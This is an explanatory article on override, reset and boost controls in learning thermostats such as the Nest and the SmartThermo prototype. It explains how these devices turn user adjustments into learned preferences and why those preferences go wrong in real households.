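# Override and reset controls in smart-home systems that learn user preferences

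## What does an adaptive heating control learn, and what can its user change?

An adaptive heating control is a thermostat, or a larger system built around one, that learns from people's adjustments which temperatures they want and when, and then sets those temperatures itself. Users can still override the current temperature setting, and on many products they can also stop the learning or erase what the system has learned.

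Overriding a device and correcting what it has learned are different tasks. Yang and Newman's *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), a study of 23 Nest users in 19 American households, describes a software designer in California who was content with his Nest, a wall thermostat that learns, in February 2012. By August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to stay, and the family turned the temperature down for her. By his account, the thermostat then treated the lower setting as his everyday preference. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he complained. He could change the temperature whenever he liked, but had found no way to change it only for his daughter's visit.

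### Setpoint, schedule and learning

A thermostat compares the room temperature with a target, the setpoint, and switches the heating or cooling on or off to close the gap. *How people use thermostats in homes* (Peffer, Pritoni and colleagues, 2011) describes a narrow band around the setpoint, typically one degree Fahrenheit either side, which keeps the equipment from switching constantly. A manual thermostat, such as the round Honeywell dial found in American homes since 1953, does little more than this, and its setpoint stays where somebody last left it.

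A programmable thermostat adds a clock and a schedule of setpoints, each with a time at which it takes effect. Honeywell produced a thermostat in 1906 that used a clock to lower the temperature at night and raise it in the morning, and California's building code has required a similar control in new homes since 1978. In 2005, only 30% of US households reported having a programmable thermostat, while 56% reported a manual one and 14% reported none. These figures are uncertain because many people do not know the term. When the national survey added a clarifying phrase to its question, the number of households reporting a programmable thermostat fell from 44.9 million in 1997 to 25.1 million in 2001.

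British homes usually use two devices to control heating. A programmer or time switch sets when the heating is on, and a separate room thermostat sets a single temperature, so the schedule contains times but no temperatures. Munton, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *How heating controls affect domestic energy demand*, analysed a 2011 survey of English households and found that 77% of those reporting timed heating ran it in two periods on a weekday, mostly around breakfast and again from late afternoon to about ten at night. Thermostats that control both times and temperature were on sale in the UK at the time, but few homes had them.

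A learning thermostat creates its own heating schedule. Yang and Newman identify the Nest, which went on sale in October 2011, as the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Its owner turned the temperature up and down as on a manual thermostat. After about a week, the device produced a first schedule, which it revised as the owner made further adjustments. The owner could also edit the schedule by hand, or switch off the learning and use the Nest as an ordinary programmable thermostat.

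Heating engineers used the word "learning" before the Nest, in a narrower sense. *Controls for domestic central heating and hot water* (2001), a British guide for installers from the Energy Efficiency Best Practice programme, defines a self-learning control as one that monitors experience and modifies its later behaviour to suit. Its example is a control that shortens the boiler's running time by learning from previous temperatures. Such a control learns about the building, while the Nest was meant to learn about the occupants, whose behaviour is less regular.

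Some people don't want their heating controlled automatically. Rubens and Knowles (2013), in *What people want from their heating controls*, collected heating diaries from 43 households in and around London and Manchester and interviewed them at home, then held design workshops where people ranked ideas for new controls. Most participants doubted that an automatic system could suit them and were reluctant to hand over control. One father said, "My days vary so much I'm not sure it could work." The exception was a group the researchers called "hands off", who had fairly regular routines and preferred not to think about their heating at all. The sample was small and not intended to be nationally representative, but the doubt is sensible because a device can't learn a routine that doesn't exist.

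### What the device stores

A learning thermostat may store four separate things: the current setpoint, the schedule, a record of past adjustments, and a learned preference model. The model consists of what the system has inferred from the record about the temperatures a household wants, and when or at what price it wants them.

The four are easiest to tell apart on SmartThermo, a prototype whose designers gave each one its own place on a tablet screen. Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, ran it in 30 UK homes for four weeks in February and March 2015. The price of energy in their trial changed every half hour, between 5 and 35 pence, and each household paid for its heating out of a £100 budget and kept what was left. The system therefore had to find out how much warmth people would give up when heat was expensive. One version left that to the user, who set the temperature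 for each price by hand. Two versions learned it, and in those the screens worked as follows:

- The home page showed the current setpoint, with plus and minus buttons beside it.
- A schedule page divided weekdays and weekends into hourly slots, in which the user marked when the boiler should be on. The user filled this in; the system did not learn it.
- A settings page carried four sliders, one for each band of prices. Their positions showed the learned preference model: the temperature that the system had inferred the user wanted at that price.
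- A history table listed the temperatures the user had entered before, each with the price at the time. By reading it, a user could see where the slider positions had come from.

Errors in these stores last for different lengths of time. A wrong setpoint affects one afternoon. A wrong schedule entry recurs daily or weekly until someone removes it, and a wrong preference model can keep producing bad setpoints after the user has corrected several of them. The man with the visiting daughter had difficulty knowing which store her stay had changed.

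On a Nest the boundaries are less clear, because the thermostat stores what it learns in the schedule itself. According to Google's current help page for Nest owners, *Disable learning for the temperature schedule*, the thermostat learns from adjustments to optimise the schedule, and if an owner stops the learning and later restarts it, it starts from the temperatures then in the schedule. So the schedule is both the timetable the device follows and the visible part of what it has learned, and anyone who edits it by hand also changes the starting point for later learning. Owners cannot easily tell whether the thermostat has learned anything that the schedule doesn't show. When Yang and Newman did their study, the manufacturer had published no details of the algorithm.

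A heating control can also change the temperature based on whether anyone is home and how fast the house warms up, neither of which is a preference. The first Nest had a motion sensor, and after about two hours without movement it switched to a temperature the owner had chosen for an empty house. That rule was fixed, but Munton and colleagues describe products that build a model to predict when people will be home and use it to set heating times. To reach 20°C by seven o'clock, a heating system has to start earlier, and how much earlier depends on the building and the weather. Installers call this optimum start, and Nest calls its version Early-On.

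Thermostats that change the temperature when everybody leaves, or start the heating ahead of the scheduled hour, can make a fault harder to find. An owner who finds the boiler running at half past five may suspect that the thermostat has learned a wrong preference, when the preference is right and the device has started early so that the house is warm on time. Google gives each function its own setting, so a Nest with schedule learning turned off may still do either of these things.

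### What the user can change

Users have five main controls, each affecting a different part of what the device stores. The table lists their usual effects and names the product when an effect is specific to one.

| Control | Current setpoint | Schedule | Learned preference model | Record of past adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adjustment | Changes, typically until the next scheduled change | Stays the same on a programmable thermostat; may change on a learning Nest | Updates | Gains an entry |
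| Boost | Gives way to continuous heating for a fixed period, usually an hour | Stays the same | Stays the same on SmartThermo | Probably no entry: SmartThermo lists temperatures, and a boost has none |
| Hold | Stays put until a set time or until the user ends it | Pauses, but remains stored | Depends on the product | Depends on the product |
| Learning off | Stays the same | Remains, and changes only by hand | Stops updating, but keeps what it has | New adjustments no longer count |
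| Reset | Nest: stays at the last temperature set | Nest: disappears if the user clears it | SmartThermo: starts again from the user's own slider positions | SmartThermo: disappears |

The ordinary temperature adjustment is the hardest control to define, because one press on a learning thermostat both changes the heating and gives the model evidence of what the user wants. Alan and colleagues built their two learning versions to treat that press differently. In the "direct learning" version, pressing plus updated the model, and the thermostat then heated to the temperature the updated model gave. The algorithm treated each input as a noisy sign of what the user wanted, so it could take several presses to move the setpoint by half a degree. In the "indirect learning" version, each press moved the setpoint by half a degree, as on any thermostat. Once the user saved the change, the model updated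 in the background. The heating followed the user's setting for an hour, with a countdown on the screen, and then returned to the learned temperature.

Boost and hold are both overrides that replace the system's chosen setpoint, and they differ mainly in how they end. A boost expires by itself. On most of the American programmable thermostats that Peffer and colleagues reviewed, a temporary override lapsed at the next scheduled change, whereas a hold was permanent and in effect turned the device back into a manual thermostat. The manufacturer Carrier monitored 35,471 programmable thermostats in the territories of four US utilities and found 53% of them in hold. However, manufacturers use "hold" for functions that work very differently, and a survey answer about "overriding" the schedule may refer to either a boost or a hold.

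Turning learning off is easily confused with resetting the schedule, and the difference matters most to a user who has just noticed a mistake. Google presents them as two steps, the second optional. Turning learning off keeps the existing schedule but stops the thermostat from learning from future adjustments. Clearing the schedule requires a separate command. If the Californian owner had turned learning off only after his daughter's temperature had entered the schedule, the thermostat would have kept following it and could not have learned a correction. If he had cleared the schedule without replacing it, the Nest would have stayed at the last temperature set, which Google compares to a hold. The newest Nest model adds a middle option, "Suggestions", between "Automatic" and "Off".

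In SmartThermo, saving a change to the preference sliders reset the learning algorithm and cleared the history table, so the designers added a confirmation message that appeared before the reset. There was no separate reset button.

The word "reset" predates adaptive heating controls and used to mean something more limited. Danfoss' *About the hot water in your home*, a card for users of a simple electronic timeswitch, explains how to reset the unit by holding down two buttons and pressing a third with a pencil or the end of a pen. This erases the date, time and settings, which someone must then re-enter using the instruction booklet. Re-entering them is a nuisance, but the timeswitch held only what a person had deliberately put there.

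### Where the boost button came from

Boost, too, predates learning thermostats. In 2001, ten years before the Nest, the Energy Efficiency Best Practice programme described a boost on controllers for electric hot water. These controllers heated the tank overnight on cheap electricity, and a boost of one or two hours let the householder heat a smaller amount during the day at the higher rate. Programmers for gas central heating also had a boost. Siemens' *How to use the clock programmer* explains a mechanical model on which the user sets the hours by sliding coloured tabs, called tappets, around a 24-hour dial. The leaflet is undated, but its instructions mention relighting the boiler's pilot light, which electronic ignition has since made unnecessary.

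The Siemens programmer has separate boost buttons for heating and for hot water. The heating button gives one hour of heat if the heating is off and extends the period by an hour if it is already on. Next to it is a button marked "override", which affects a longer period. If the heating is scheduled from five until ten in the evening, pressing override at four starts it immediately and keeps it on until ten, while pressing it at nine turns the heating off until seven the next morning.

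A boost is useful because nobody has to remember to cancel it. Some of the householders Rubens and Knowles visited had timers on the boiler that could not bring the next heating period forward. When they wanted heat between periods, they switched from "timed" to "constant", and several admitted that they sometimes forgot to switch back. In the 2011 survey that Munton and colleagues analysed, 59% of centrally heated English households reported using boost heating. The survey counted any switching on of the boiler by hand outside the programmed hours, with or without a boost button. Only about half of these households gave usable figures for how many hours they used it in a week, so the amounts are uncertain, but around half of those that did reported four hours or less.

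A boost on one of these systems adds heating time but doesn't make the room warmer than its setpoint, because the room thermostat still stops the boiler at that temperature. SmartThermo's boost also overrides the setpoint and runs the heating continuously for the hour.

On a timer, a one-hour boost doesn't change tomorrow's schedule. When the device learns, somebody has to decide whether the boost met a passing need or reflected what the household generally prefers. Alan and colleagues made that decision for their users in advance by making the boost button a way to mark exceptions, which the system would not learn from.

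## How does a thermostat turn adjustments into learned preferences?

When someone turns up the heating without marking the change as an exception, a learning thermostat needs a rule for how much to alter its later settings. In a room usually at 20°C, one request for 23°C may raise the next day's temperature by three degrees, by about half a degree or not at all, depending on the rule its designers chose. In the 1990s, the controller in an experimental house in Colorado treated a correction as a penalty to avoid. A statistical model from Zurich, published in 2013, treats a correction as an imprecise measurement of what the person wants. After their first week or so, Nest thermostats change the schedule only when similar adjustments recur.

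### A correction as a cost

The Adaptive House was a three-room 1905 schoolhouse near Boulder, converted into a home and fitted with nearly five miles of sensor wiring. Mozer's *The Neural Network House* (1998) explains that the project tested whether a house could program itself by observing the people in it. The control system, ACHE (Adaptive Control of Home Environments), ran the lighting, air heating, water heating and ventilation. Sensors in each room reported temperature, light, sound, movement and the setting on that room's thermostat, so ACHE had a record of every correction a resident made.

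The obvious method would have been to train the system to reproduce the settings that residents chose. Mozer rejected it because it leaves out energy. Keeping the house at 70°F (21°C) day and night would satisfy the residents, and switching everything off would save the most energy, but neither is any use alone. ACHE therefore minimised the long-run average of a sum:

total cost = discomfort cost + energy cost

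ACHE had to express both energy use and discomfort in dollars. Utility bills gave the price of energy. When a resident changed a setting, the system treated the change as evidence that its choice was wrong and added a charge for discomfort.

How large should that charge be? Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, in *The Neurothermostat* (1997), based it on lost work. They asked how many working hours a person would lose by spending 24 hours in a home 5°C colder than desired, and multiplied the answer by an hourly salary of $28. For each ten minutes with somebody at home, the charge was

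28 × (hours lost) × (10/1440) × (degrees from the setpoint, less one)² / 25

The first degree of difference costs nothing, and neither does any temperature in an empty house. If the loss is one hour, a room 3°C below the setpoint costs about 3 cents every ten minutes, and a room 6°C below costs about 19 cents. Running the furnace for ten minutes cost about 12 cents. Mozer also tried adjusting the conversion over several months based on how much the residents were willing to pay for gas and electricity.

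Every ten minutes, the heating controller used these charges to estimate the total cost of possible sequences of switching the furnace on and off over the next two hours. It based the estimates on a model of how the house warmed and a prediction of when somebody would be home. It then carried out only the first step of the cheapest sequence before planning again.

In simulations using eight months of records of when the resident was at home, this came to $6.77 a day, against $7.85 for a constant 22.5°C and $8.12 for a thermostat that lowered the temperature during usual working hours. These sums include the charge for discomfort, so the differences between them are not savings on a bill. The simulations fixed the desired temperature at 22.5°C and gave the controller an exact model of the house. They are good evidence that a controller can learn when people will be home, but they did not test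 whether it can learn from people's temperature corrections.

The lighting controller did learn from corrections, and it did so in the real house. Mozer describes a typical sequence:

1. When a resident first entered a room, ACHE left the light off, because it started from the assumption that the resident had no preference.
2. If the resident switched the light on, ACHE recorded a discomfort cost for leaving it off. Next time it turned the light on at the lowest brightness.
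3. If the resident turned the light up, the low setting incurred a cost too, and ACHE chose a brighter one on the next visit.

Within three or four visits, ACHE usually found the dimmest setting that the resident didn't correct. After that, it occasionally "tested" the resident with a dimmer setting. If nobody complained, ACHE lowered the recorded cost of that setting and eventually adopted it.

### Overrides in reinforcement learning

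The lighting controller used reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions and learns from the costs or rewards that follow. An override can enter its objective as a penalty:

cost of an action = energy used × price + penalty × number of overrides

Mozer, Dodier and colleagues report in *Lessons From An Adaptive House* that electricity for the lights cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour and that each device a resident adjusted by hand added one cent. One correction therefore added as much as running a 100-watt lamp for about 83 minutes.

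The controller kept an estimated cost for every action in every situation. After each action, it moved the estimate part of the way towards the actual cost. Suppose it moves halfway each time, and a visit to the room uses 0.2 cents of electricity with dim light and 0.4 cents with bright light. The controller starts with dim light because it is cheaper. A correction raises the cost of that visit to 1.2 cents, so the estimate for dim light rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and the controller switches to bright light. Two later uncorrected tests with dim light lower its estimate to 0.45 and then 0.325, making it the cheaper choice again.

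In this example, a resident doing nothing twice cancels one correction. A larger penalty would make the correction last longer but use more electricity, so choosing the penalty means deciding how often the system may annoy people to save energy. The method also counts doing nothing as satisfaction, even when a resident noticed the dim light but didn't bother to get up.

Heating can use the same objective, but learning is slower. A house takes time to warm up, so somebody who turns up the thermostat at seven may be reacting to a decision the controller made at half past five. With lighting, each decision replaces the one before, so it is clear which one a correction refers to. The heating controller also has fewer chances to learn, because people correct the heating less often than they enter a room.

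Researchers still find it hard to run reinforcement learning in homes. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) compared it with model predictive control for residential heating and cooling. Model predictive control plans ahead using an explicit model, much as the Neurothermostat did. Reinforcement learning reduced the engineering work but brought trade-offs in accuracy and robustness. It was also difficult to start the controller safely and to keep its learning sound while it ran in a live building. A controller that learned from overrides would face both problems, since it would need to make mistakes in an occupied home before anyone corrected it.

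### A price for comfort

The Adaptive House set its own price on discomfort. *An Active Learning Approach to Home Heating in the Smart Grid* (Shann and Seuken, 2013) describes a system designed to learn that price from each user. It is meant for homes where the cost of energy changes through the day, so users can't reasonably reset the thermostat at every change. At most once a day, the system asks what temperature the user wants at the current energy price, and it sets all other temperatures itself.

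The model starts from utility, a measure of how good a situation is for the user, here in money. Utility is the value of the warmth minus its cost:

u = a − b·exp(−c·Tout)·(Tpref − T)² − p·|T − Tout|

T is the indoor temperature, Tout is the outdoor temperature, and Tpref is the temperature the user would choose if heat were free. The value of being at that ideal temperature is a. The middle term is the comfort loss, which is quadratic, so being two degrees away from the ideal is four times as bad as being one degree away. The user's sensitivity to this difference is b, and c lets that sensitivity rise in cold weather. The last term is the heating bill. Heat escapes in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, so each extra degree costs the same amount, p.

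The best temperature is the one at which a little more warmth would add exactly as much comfort as cost. Setting the derivative of u to zero gives, for heating,

T = Tpref − p·exp(c·Tout)/(2b)

The amount a has dropped out, so the system never has to learn it. Take a user with Tpref of 21°C and b of 0.05, on a day when it is 0°C outside. The exponential then equals one, and the formula becomes 21 − 10p. If prices are in pounds and cover the range that households faced in the SmartThermo trial, the results are:

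| Price | Reduction from 21°C | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 20.5°C |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 19.0°C |
| 0.35 | 3.5 | 17.5°C |

The middle row shows why the reduction stops at 19°C. At a price of 0.20, going from 20°C to 19°C saves 20 pence and loses 15 pence of comfort, so it is worthwhile. Going on to 18°C would save another 20 pence but lose 25 pence of comfort.

The system therefore learns a relation between price and temperature, which it can't determine from a single request. A request for 19°C at a price of 0.20 fits the user in the table, but it fits equally well a user whose ideal is 20°C and who is twice as sensitive, with b at 0.10. At a price of 0.35, the first user wants 17.5°C and the second wants 18.25°C. The system needs requests at different prices to tell them apart.

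For this reason, Shann and Seuken focused much of their work on choosing when to ask the user. At each step of the day, the algorithm compares the benefit of asking now with the expected benefit of waiting for a more informative price. They tested four methods, including asking at random, in 100 simulated trials of 30 days each. The best method asked when doing so would most reduce the user's expected loss of utility. It was never worse than the others and was clearly better in most settings.

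The simulated users all behaved according to the formula, apart from random errors in their answers, and their characteristics came from the same distribution that the algorithm assumed at the start. The result therefore measures how quickly the method learns about people who fit the model, but doesn't show whether real households fit it. The model also ignores the time a house takes to warm up. Shann and Seuken (2014), in *Adaptive Home Heating under Weather and Price Uncertainty using GPs and MDPs*, added planning so that the system could heat the house before an expected price rise, but they assumed that it already knew the user's preferences.

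### Why a request for 23°C may produce 20.6°C

Shann and Seuken assume that people make mistakes when they enter a temperature, so they treat each entry as the temperature that is best for the user plus a random error. The system combines each entry with what it had already inferred using Bayes' rule, a formula for revising an estimate from new evidence.

The full model revises several numbers at once, but a version with a single number shows the principle. Hold the price and the weather constant and let the system learn only one preferred temperature. Its starting estimate is 20°C with a variance of 1, meaning that the true value probably lies within a degree or so. The variance of the error in each request is 4, so a typical request misses by about two degrees. The rule for updating is

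new estimate = old estimate + K × (request − old estimate)

where K is the variance of the estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. The user now asks for 23°C three times:

| Request | K | Estimate before | Estimate after | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/5 = 0.20 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.80/4.80 = 0.17 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 0.67 |
| Third | 0.67/4.67 = 0.14 | 21.0 | 21.3 | 0.57 |

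Each request moves the estimate less than the one before, because the estimate has become more certain and is closer to the requested temperature. The starting estimate counts as much as four requests. Bringing the estimate to 22.5°C would take 20 identical requests.

Someone who is cold and asks for 23°C usually knows what they want now, but the model treats the request only as evidence about a lasting preference. If the thermostat then heats to the new estimate, the person gets 20.6°C and may well conclude that the control is broken. The model's caution would serve people well if their entries really were as unreliable as it assumes, because a slip of the finger or one chilly evening would hardly affect the rest of the winter.

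How far the system follows a request depends on the error variance, which the designer chooses and the user never sees. Shann and Seuken set it at 0.5 in their main simulations. With that value in the one-number version, the first request for 23°C moves the estimate from 20°C to 22°C, and the second moves it to 22.4°C. With a larger variance, the same two requests would move the estimate less, and the thermostat would seem less responsive.

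Shann and Seuken acknowledge in a footnote that setting a temperature different from the one requested "may be confusing for the user in practice". They suggest that the thermostat could ignore the model for one time step, which lasted two hours in their main simulations, and use the temperature the person entered. The system could still use the request as evidence for later. The two learning versions of SmartThermo correspond to these alternatives. "Direct learning" heated to the updated estimate, while "indirect learning" heated to the temperature the user entered for an hour.

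### Nest's pattern rules

Nest thermostats use rules that an owner can follow without any statistics. Google's *How Nest thermostats learn* sets them out for the Nest Thermostat E and for the Learning Thermostat up to its third generation. From the first day, the thermostat adds the temperatures people choose to the schedule it is building. After about a week it becomes less sensitive, and from then on it learns only from a pattern of at least two similar changes. The days on which those changes occur determine which days of the schedule it alters:

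| Two similar changes on | Days altered in the schedule |
|---|---|
| Two weekdays in a row, such as Monday and Tuesday | Monday to Friday |
| The same day in two successive weeks, such as two Mondays | That day every week |
| Saturday and Sunday | Saturday and Sunday |
| A weekday and a weekend day in a row, such as Friday and Saturday | All seven days |

The Bayesian model updates slightly after every request. A Nest that has finished its first week doesn't change its schedule after one adjustment, but it may change the whole week's schedule after a second, similar one. For example, adjusting it for late evenings on a Friday and a Saturday can change the schedule for the other five days, even if nobody touched the thermostat on those days. Google doesn't say how close two adjustments must be in time or temperature to count as similar.

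The thermostat keeps separate schedules for heating and cooling, and when an owner first switches from one to the other, it begins another seven days of sensitive learning. An owner who is used to the thermostat disregarding single adjustments may find that, in the first hot spell, every adjustment affects what it learns.

According to Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*, when the thermostat learns from a pattern, it uses only temperatures that someone has set at least once, and it does not change schedule entries that the owner made by hand. Shann and Seuken's formula, by contrast, can choose 17.5°C for someone who has never asked for that temperature.

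Nest's designers came to the first of these rules by trial and error. According to Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), early versions saved energy by turning the heating down to temperatures that users had never chosen, and the users disliked it. Versions that started from a ready-made schedule also did badly, because people over-adjusted to get away from it and their thermostats learned schedules that wasted more energy than if they had started with a blank schedule. The company therefore began with a blank schedule and made the thermostat learn quickly at first. The paper gives no figures for these trials, but the second finding is a warning that a system's starting settings influence the corrections it receives.

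The 2014 paper describes a redesigned algorithm that used the entire history of a household's adjustments, together with the room temperature and whether anyone was home. Like ACHE, it counted a lack of adjustments as satisfaction. Nest Labs gives the example of a user who installed the thermostat in December and wanted 72°F at nine in the morning, but some weeks later began repeatedly turning it down to 69°F. The old algorithm would have missed the change, while the new one moved the setting to 69°F. The new algorithm also gave more weight than before to adjustments that save energy. Mozer had also made energy part of the learning, but Nest did so by changing how much each adjustment counts, which an owner is unlikely to notice.

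The company ran a six-week trial in late summer to test whether the new version suited people better. It told all participants that they were getting a new algorithm, but gave half of them the old one. Those with the new version adjusted the temperature 8% less often (30.7 times on average, against 33.3) and edited the schedule 31% less often. In a survey afterwards, 46% of them preferred the new version. Among people still using the old one, 36% also preferred the supposedly new algorithm, which suggests that much of the approval came from being told they had a new algorithm. The paper doesn't report how many people took part, so the 8% difference could be due to chance. Schedule edits fell by a larger percentage, but from fewer than two per household.

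An adjustment every day or so gives a thermostat little to learn from, and Nest's engineers considered how to get more adjustments. *Energy efficiency promoting schedule learning algorithms for intelligent thermostat* (Matsuoka, Astier and colleagues, 2016), a patent assigned to Google, describes a thermostat that keeps a requested temperature only for a set interval, about two hours in one version. It then returns to another setting, which in some versions uses less energy, so that the user "is urged to make further immediate-control inputs". Somebody who wants a warm evening has to ask two or three times, and each request gives the system more evidence. Google did not necessarily sell a thermostat that works this way. According to the help page, a Nest Learning Thermostat on its first day holds the chosen temperature until somebody changes it.

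The fourth-generation Nest, the newest, learns differently from earlier models, according to Google Nest's *An introduction to learning*. Its help page, Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, contains no rule about two similar changes. The page says the thermostat shows a message when it is learning from an adjustment, and that once it has learned enough it may change a preset temperature, move a scheduled event or add a new one. In the "Suggestions" setting, the thermostat sends the proposed change to the owner's phone and changes the schedule only if the owner accepts.

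## Why do learned preferences go wrong?

A learning thermostat can apply its rules correctly and still produce a schedule that nobody in the house wants. It learns from adjustments, but an adjustment doesn't show why somebody made it or whether the reason will still hold next week. Yang and Newman give the fullest account of the results, based on interviews with 23 Nest users between February and September 2012, less than a year after the device went on sale.

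### What Nest owners reported

Ten of the 19 households also kept a diary for three weeks. They noted when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they felt about it. Once a week they uploaded screenshots of the schedule, so the researchers could compare the diaries with what the thermostat had stored. Eight of the ten had owned their Nest for less than three weeks when the diary began.

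The study's participants were early adopters. The Nest cost $249 when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40, and most of them were affluent and technically skilled. Of the 19 people in charge of the thermostat, 18 were men. Such owners probably notice and fix more errors than most people would. The study is also weak evidence about people who live with a thermostat someone else chose.

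One man's Nest thermostat learned too readily from a temporary change, when his pregnant daughter came to stay. He objected that it could see only "the clock schedule, and we don't live by the clock". Another owner had the opposite complaint and called the Nest "arrogant". They would set it to 75°F in the evening, expecting that to last the night, but the thermostat would go back to some other temperature.

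A software developer in Minnesota had both kinds of trouble. He adjusted his new Nest constantly in the first week "because it was fun to do", then looked at the schedule and found it "all over the map". He erased it and started again, making no more than three changes a day so that the device would have less to copy. After nine months he reported that it had stopped learning, which he thought was "probably my fault". He said it had worked until he deleted the temporary changes it had saved, and that he had since typed in every entry himself.

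Nobody established what had happened, and he had no way to find out whether his thermostat was working as designed. It may have been, if the 2012 software already followed Google's current rules, which protect manual entries and ignore single adjustments after the first week.

Other owners were content. Yang and Newman write that the Nest remembered settings "well enough" for more than half of the participants, but they name only nine of the 23 as examples. They name eight others for whom the learning did not work well. Many of the nine kept regular hours or a fairly constant temperature, so their thermostats had little to learn. Owners in both groups generally left the learning on and corrected the schedule by hand.

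### What an adjustment leaves out

Most of these errors began with an adjustment whose reason the thermostat could not detect. Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, reviewed 541 studies and found that people can make the same override for different reasons. The system may have predicted wrongly, or somebody may simply want to be in charge. People may also have reached a compromise, be looking after a vulnerable relative, or be unable to afford the schedule. A wrong prediction should change the model, but extra warmth for a sick child should end when the child recovers. A family that turns the heating down because of the bill has not come to prefer a cold house. The thermostat's log holds only the time and size of each change, so all of these cases can look identical.

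Errors also arise when the model lacks a variable that matters, because it then attributes the user's adjustment to a variable it does have. Suppose a Monday and a Tuesday are unusually hot, and somebody lowers the thermostat to 72°F on both afternoons. The older Nests' pattern rules then change the schedule for all five weekdays. The new setting stays in the schedule when the weather cools, because the system has treated a response to heat as a preference about weekday afternoons. SmartThermo's model, which related temperature only to price, could make the same kind of error.

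Even room temperature explains fewer thermostat adjustments than one might expect. *CityLearn v2* (2024) describes a simulator for managing energy in groups of buildings, which includes a model of when people override their thermostats. To build the model, the developers kept only the homes where people tended to raise the setpoint when the room was cooler. They accepted a correlation as weak as −0.20 and excluded the homes that did not meet that threshold.

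Changing routines and one-off events cause a further difficulty, because a remedy for one makes the other worse. Take the one-number Bayesian learner again, with its starting estimate of 20°C worth four requests. A guest stays for twelve days, and each day somebody asks for 18°C:

estimate after the visit = (4 × 20 + 12 × 18) / 16 = 18.5°C

The guest leaves and the family goes back to asking for 20°C. The estimate now has the weight of 16 requests, so raising it to 19.5°C takes 32 more. The visit pushed every request in the same direction, so the errors did not cancel out over the twelve days as random slips would have.

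This learner recovers slowly because it is designed as if preferences never change. If its designer made it discount older requests, it would recover sooner, but it would also adapt to the next guest sooner. The adjustments a household makes during a guest's two-week stay can look the same as those it makes in the first two weeks of a new job, even though the job may change its routine for years.

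The Nest was especially likely to copy one-off events because it learned fastest in the first week, when owners were still playing with it. Several of Yang and Newman's participants had expected it to work out a good average and were disappointed that it memorised their changes instead. One thought his schedule was "more crazy and detailed" than it needed to be, and joked that his fiddling might have cost him an extra $300. Another found his first schedule three days after installing the thermostat and rewrote it three days after that.

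### Several people, one thermostat

A professor in Colorado set his Nest's schedule by hand to keep his family's adjustments out of it. He believed they chose needlessly high or low temperatures and often forgot to change them before going out. His family may have seen things differently, but Yang and Newman interviewed only him.

A thermostat that records adjustments but not who made them has to treat the household as one person. If one partner sets it to 19°C and the other to 22°C equally often, a model that averages will settle near 20.5°C, which suits neither, and will treat their disagreement as random error. If one of them uses the thermostat more, the model moves towards that person's preference.

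*Thermostat wars?* (Sintov, White and Walpole, 2019) examines how often people disagree about the temperature at home. The researchers recruited participants door to door in Columbus, Ohio, in the autumn of 2017. The final sample had 112 people, each from a different household of two or more. Every evening for two weeks, they reported whether anyone had adjusted the thermostat and what people at home had said about the temperature. They completed 1,413 of a possible 1,568 daily reports.

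Participants reported some discussion of the temperature on 243 days. Where the reports had enough detail, the researchers sorted the discussions by whether people agreed at the start and at the end:

| Type of discussion | At the start | At the end | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Agreed | Agreed | 55 |
| Compromise | Disagreed | Agreed | 58 |
| Conflict | Disagreed | Disagreed | 31 |

Unresolved conflict was uncommon, occurring on about 2% of the days with an answer. The researchers expected more thermostat adjustments on days with a conflict but found fewer. After accounting for whether anyone was uncomfortable, a conflict cut the odds of an adjustment to about a quarter, while an agreement or a compromise more than doubled them.

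A day of open disagreement is likely to leave no trace in a learning thermostat's data. A compromise does leave a trace, but the recorded temperature may be nobody's first choice. The data may also represent some people better than others. Women reported being uncomfortable themselves on an average of 0.77 days in the fortnight, compared with 0.21 for men, but men were more likely to report the agreements and compromises that tended to go with an adjustment.

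These results are tentative. Only one person reported from each household, so men and women may have described similar conversations differently. The sample was unusually well off and well educated, and the model was based on only 31 conflicts. Sintov and colleagues studied thermostats in general, so applying their results to learning devices is an inference.

*Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) uses records that customers of ecobee, a thermostat manufacturer, had agreed to share. It relies mainly on 1,410 homes with a single occupant, because separating the behaviour of several people is harder. Researchers can leave shared homes out of their analysis, but a thermostat sold to the public has to work in them too.

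### Would more sensors solve the problem?

Yang and Newman argue that a gap between what a system can sense and what people intend would remain however many sensors it had, because some behaviour is unpredictable, some preferences change, and some events are too rare to form a pattern. They therefore suggest letting people mark exceptions. The 2012 Nest may also have measured too little. Yang and Newman accept that it ignored many things a thermostat could sense fairly easily, including humidity, outdoor temperature, sunshine and how active people were.

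Auffenberg, Stein and Rogers (2015), in *A Heating Agent using a Personalised Thermal Comfort Model to Save Energy*, instead cite the same study as evidence that the Nest predicted comfort badly, and set out to predict it better. Their model combines two standard formulas for an average person's comfort, one based on the body's heat balance and the other on how people adapt to the weather. It takes in outdoor temperature, indoor humidity and season, and learns how strongly each affects a particular user. On records from 553 people in Pakistan, Athens and the San Francisco Bay area, it predicted comfort ratings 17.5 to 23.5% more accurately than the standard formulas, and generally needed only about ten ratings from each person.

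This approach has an advantage over learning a timetable. If a system could predict what temperature would be comfortable for the people in a room at any moment, the reason somebody adjusted the thermostat last Tuesday would matter much less. The system would cool the house while the pregnant daughter was there and stop when she left, without adding her visit to a schedule. The advantage depends on how well a system can make that prediction, and on whether comfort is all that people want from their heating.

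Recent results on predicting preferences are modest. In *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 14 people to predict whether they wanted to be cooler, warmer or neither. The models used heart rate, skin temperature at the wrist and ankle, and the temperature close to the body. On average they were right about 70% of the time, but accuracy for individuals ranged from 39% to 93%. Including up to eight hours of weather data made no significant difference.

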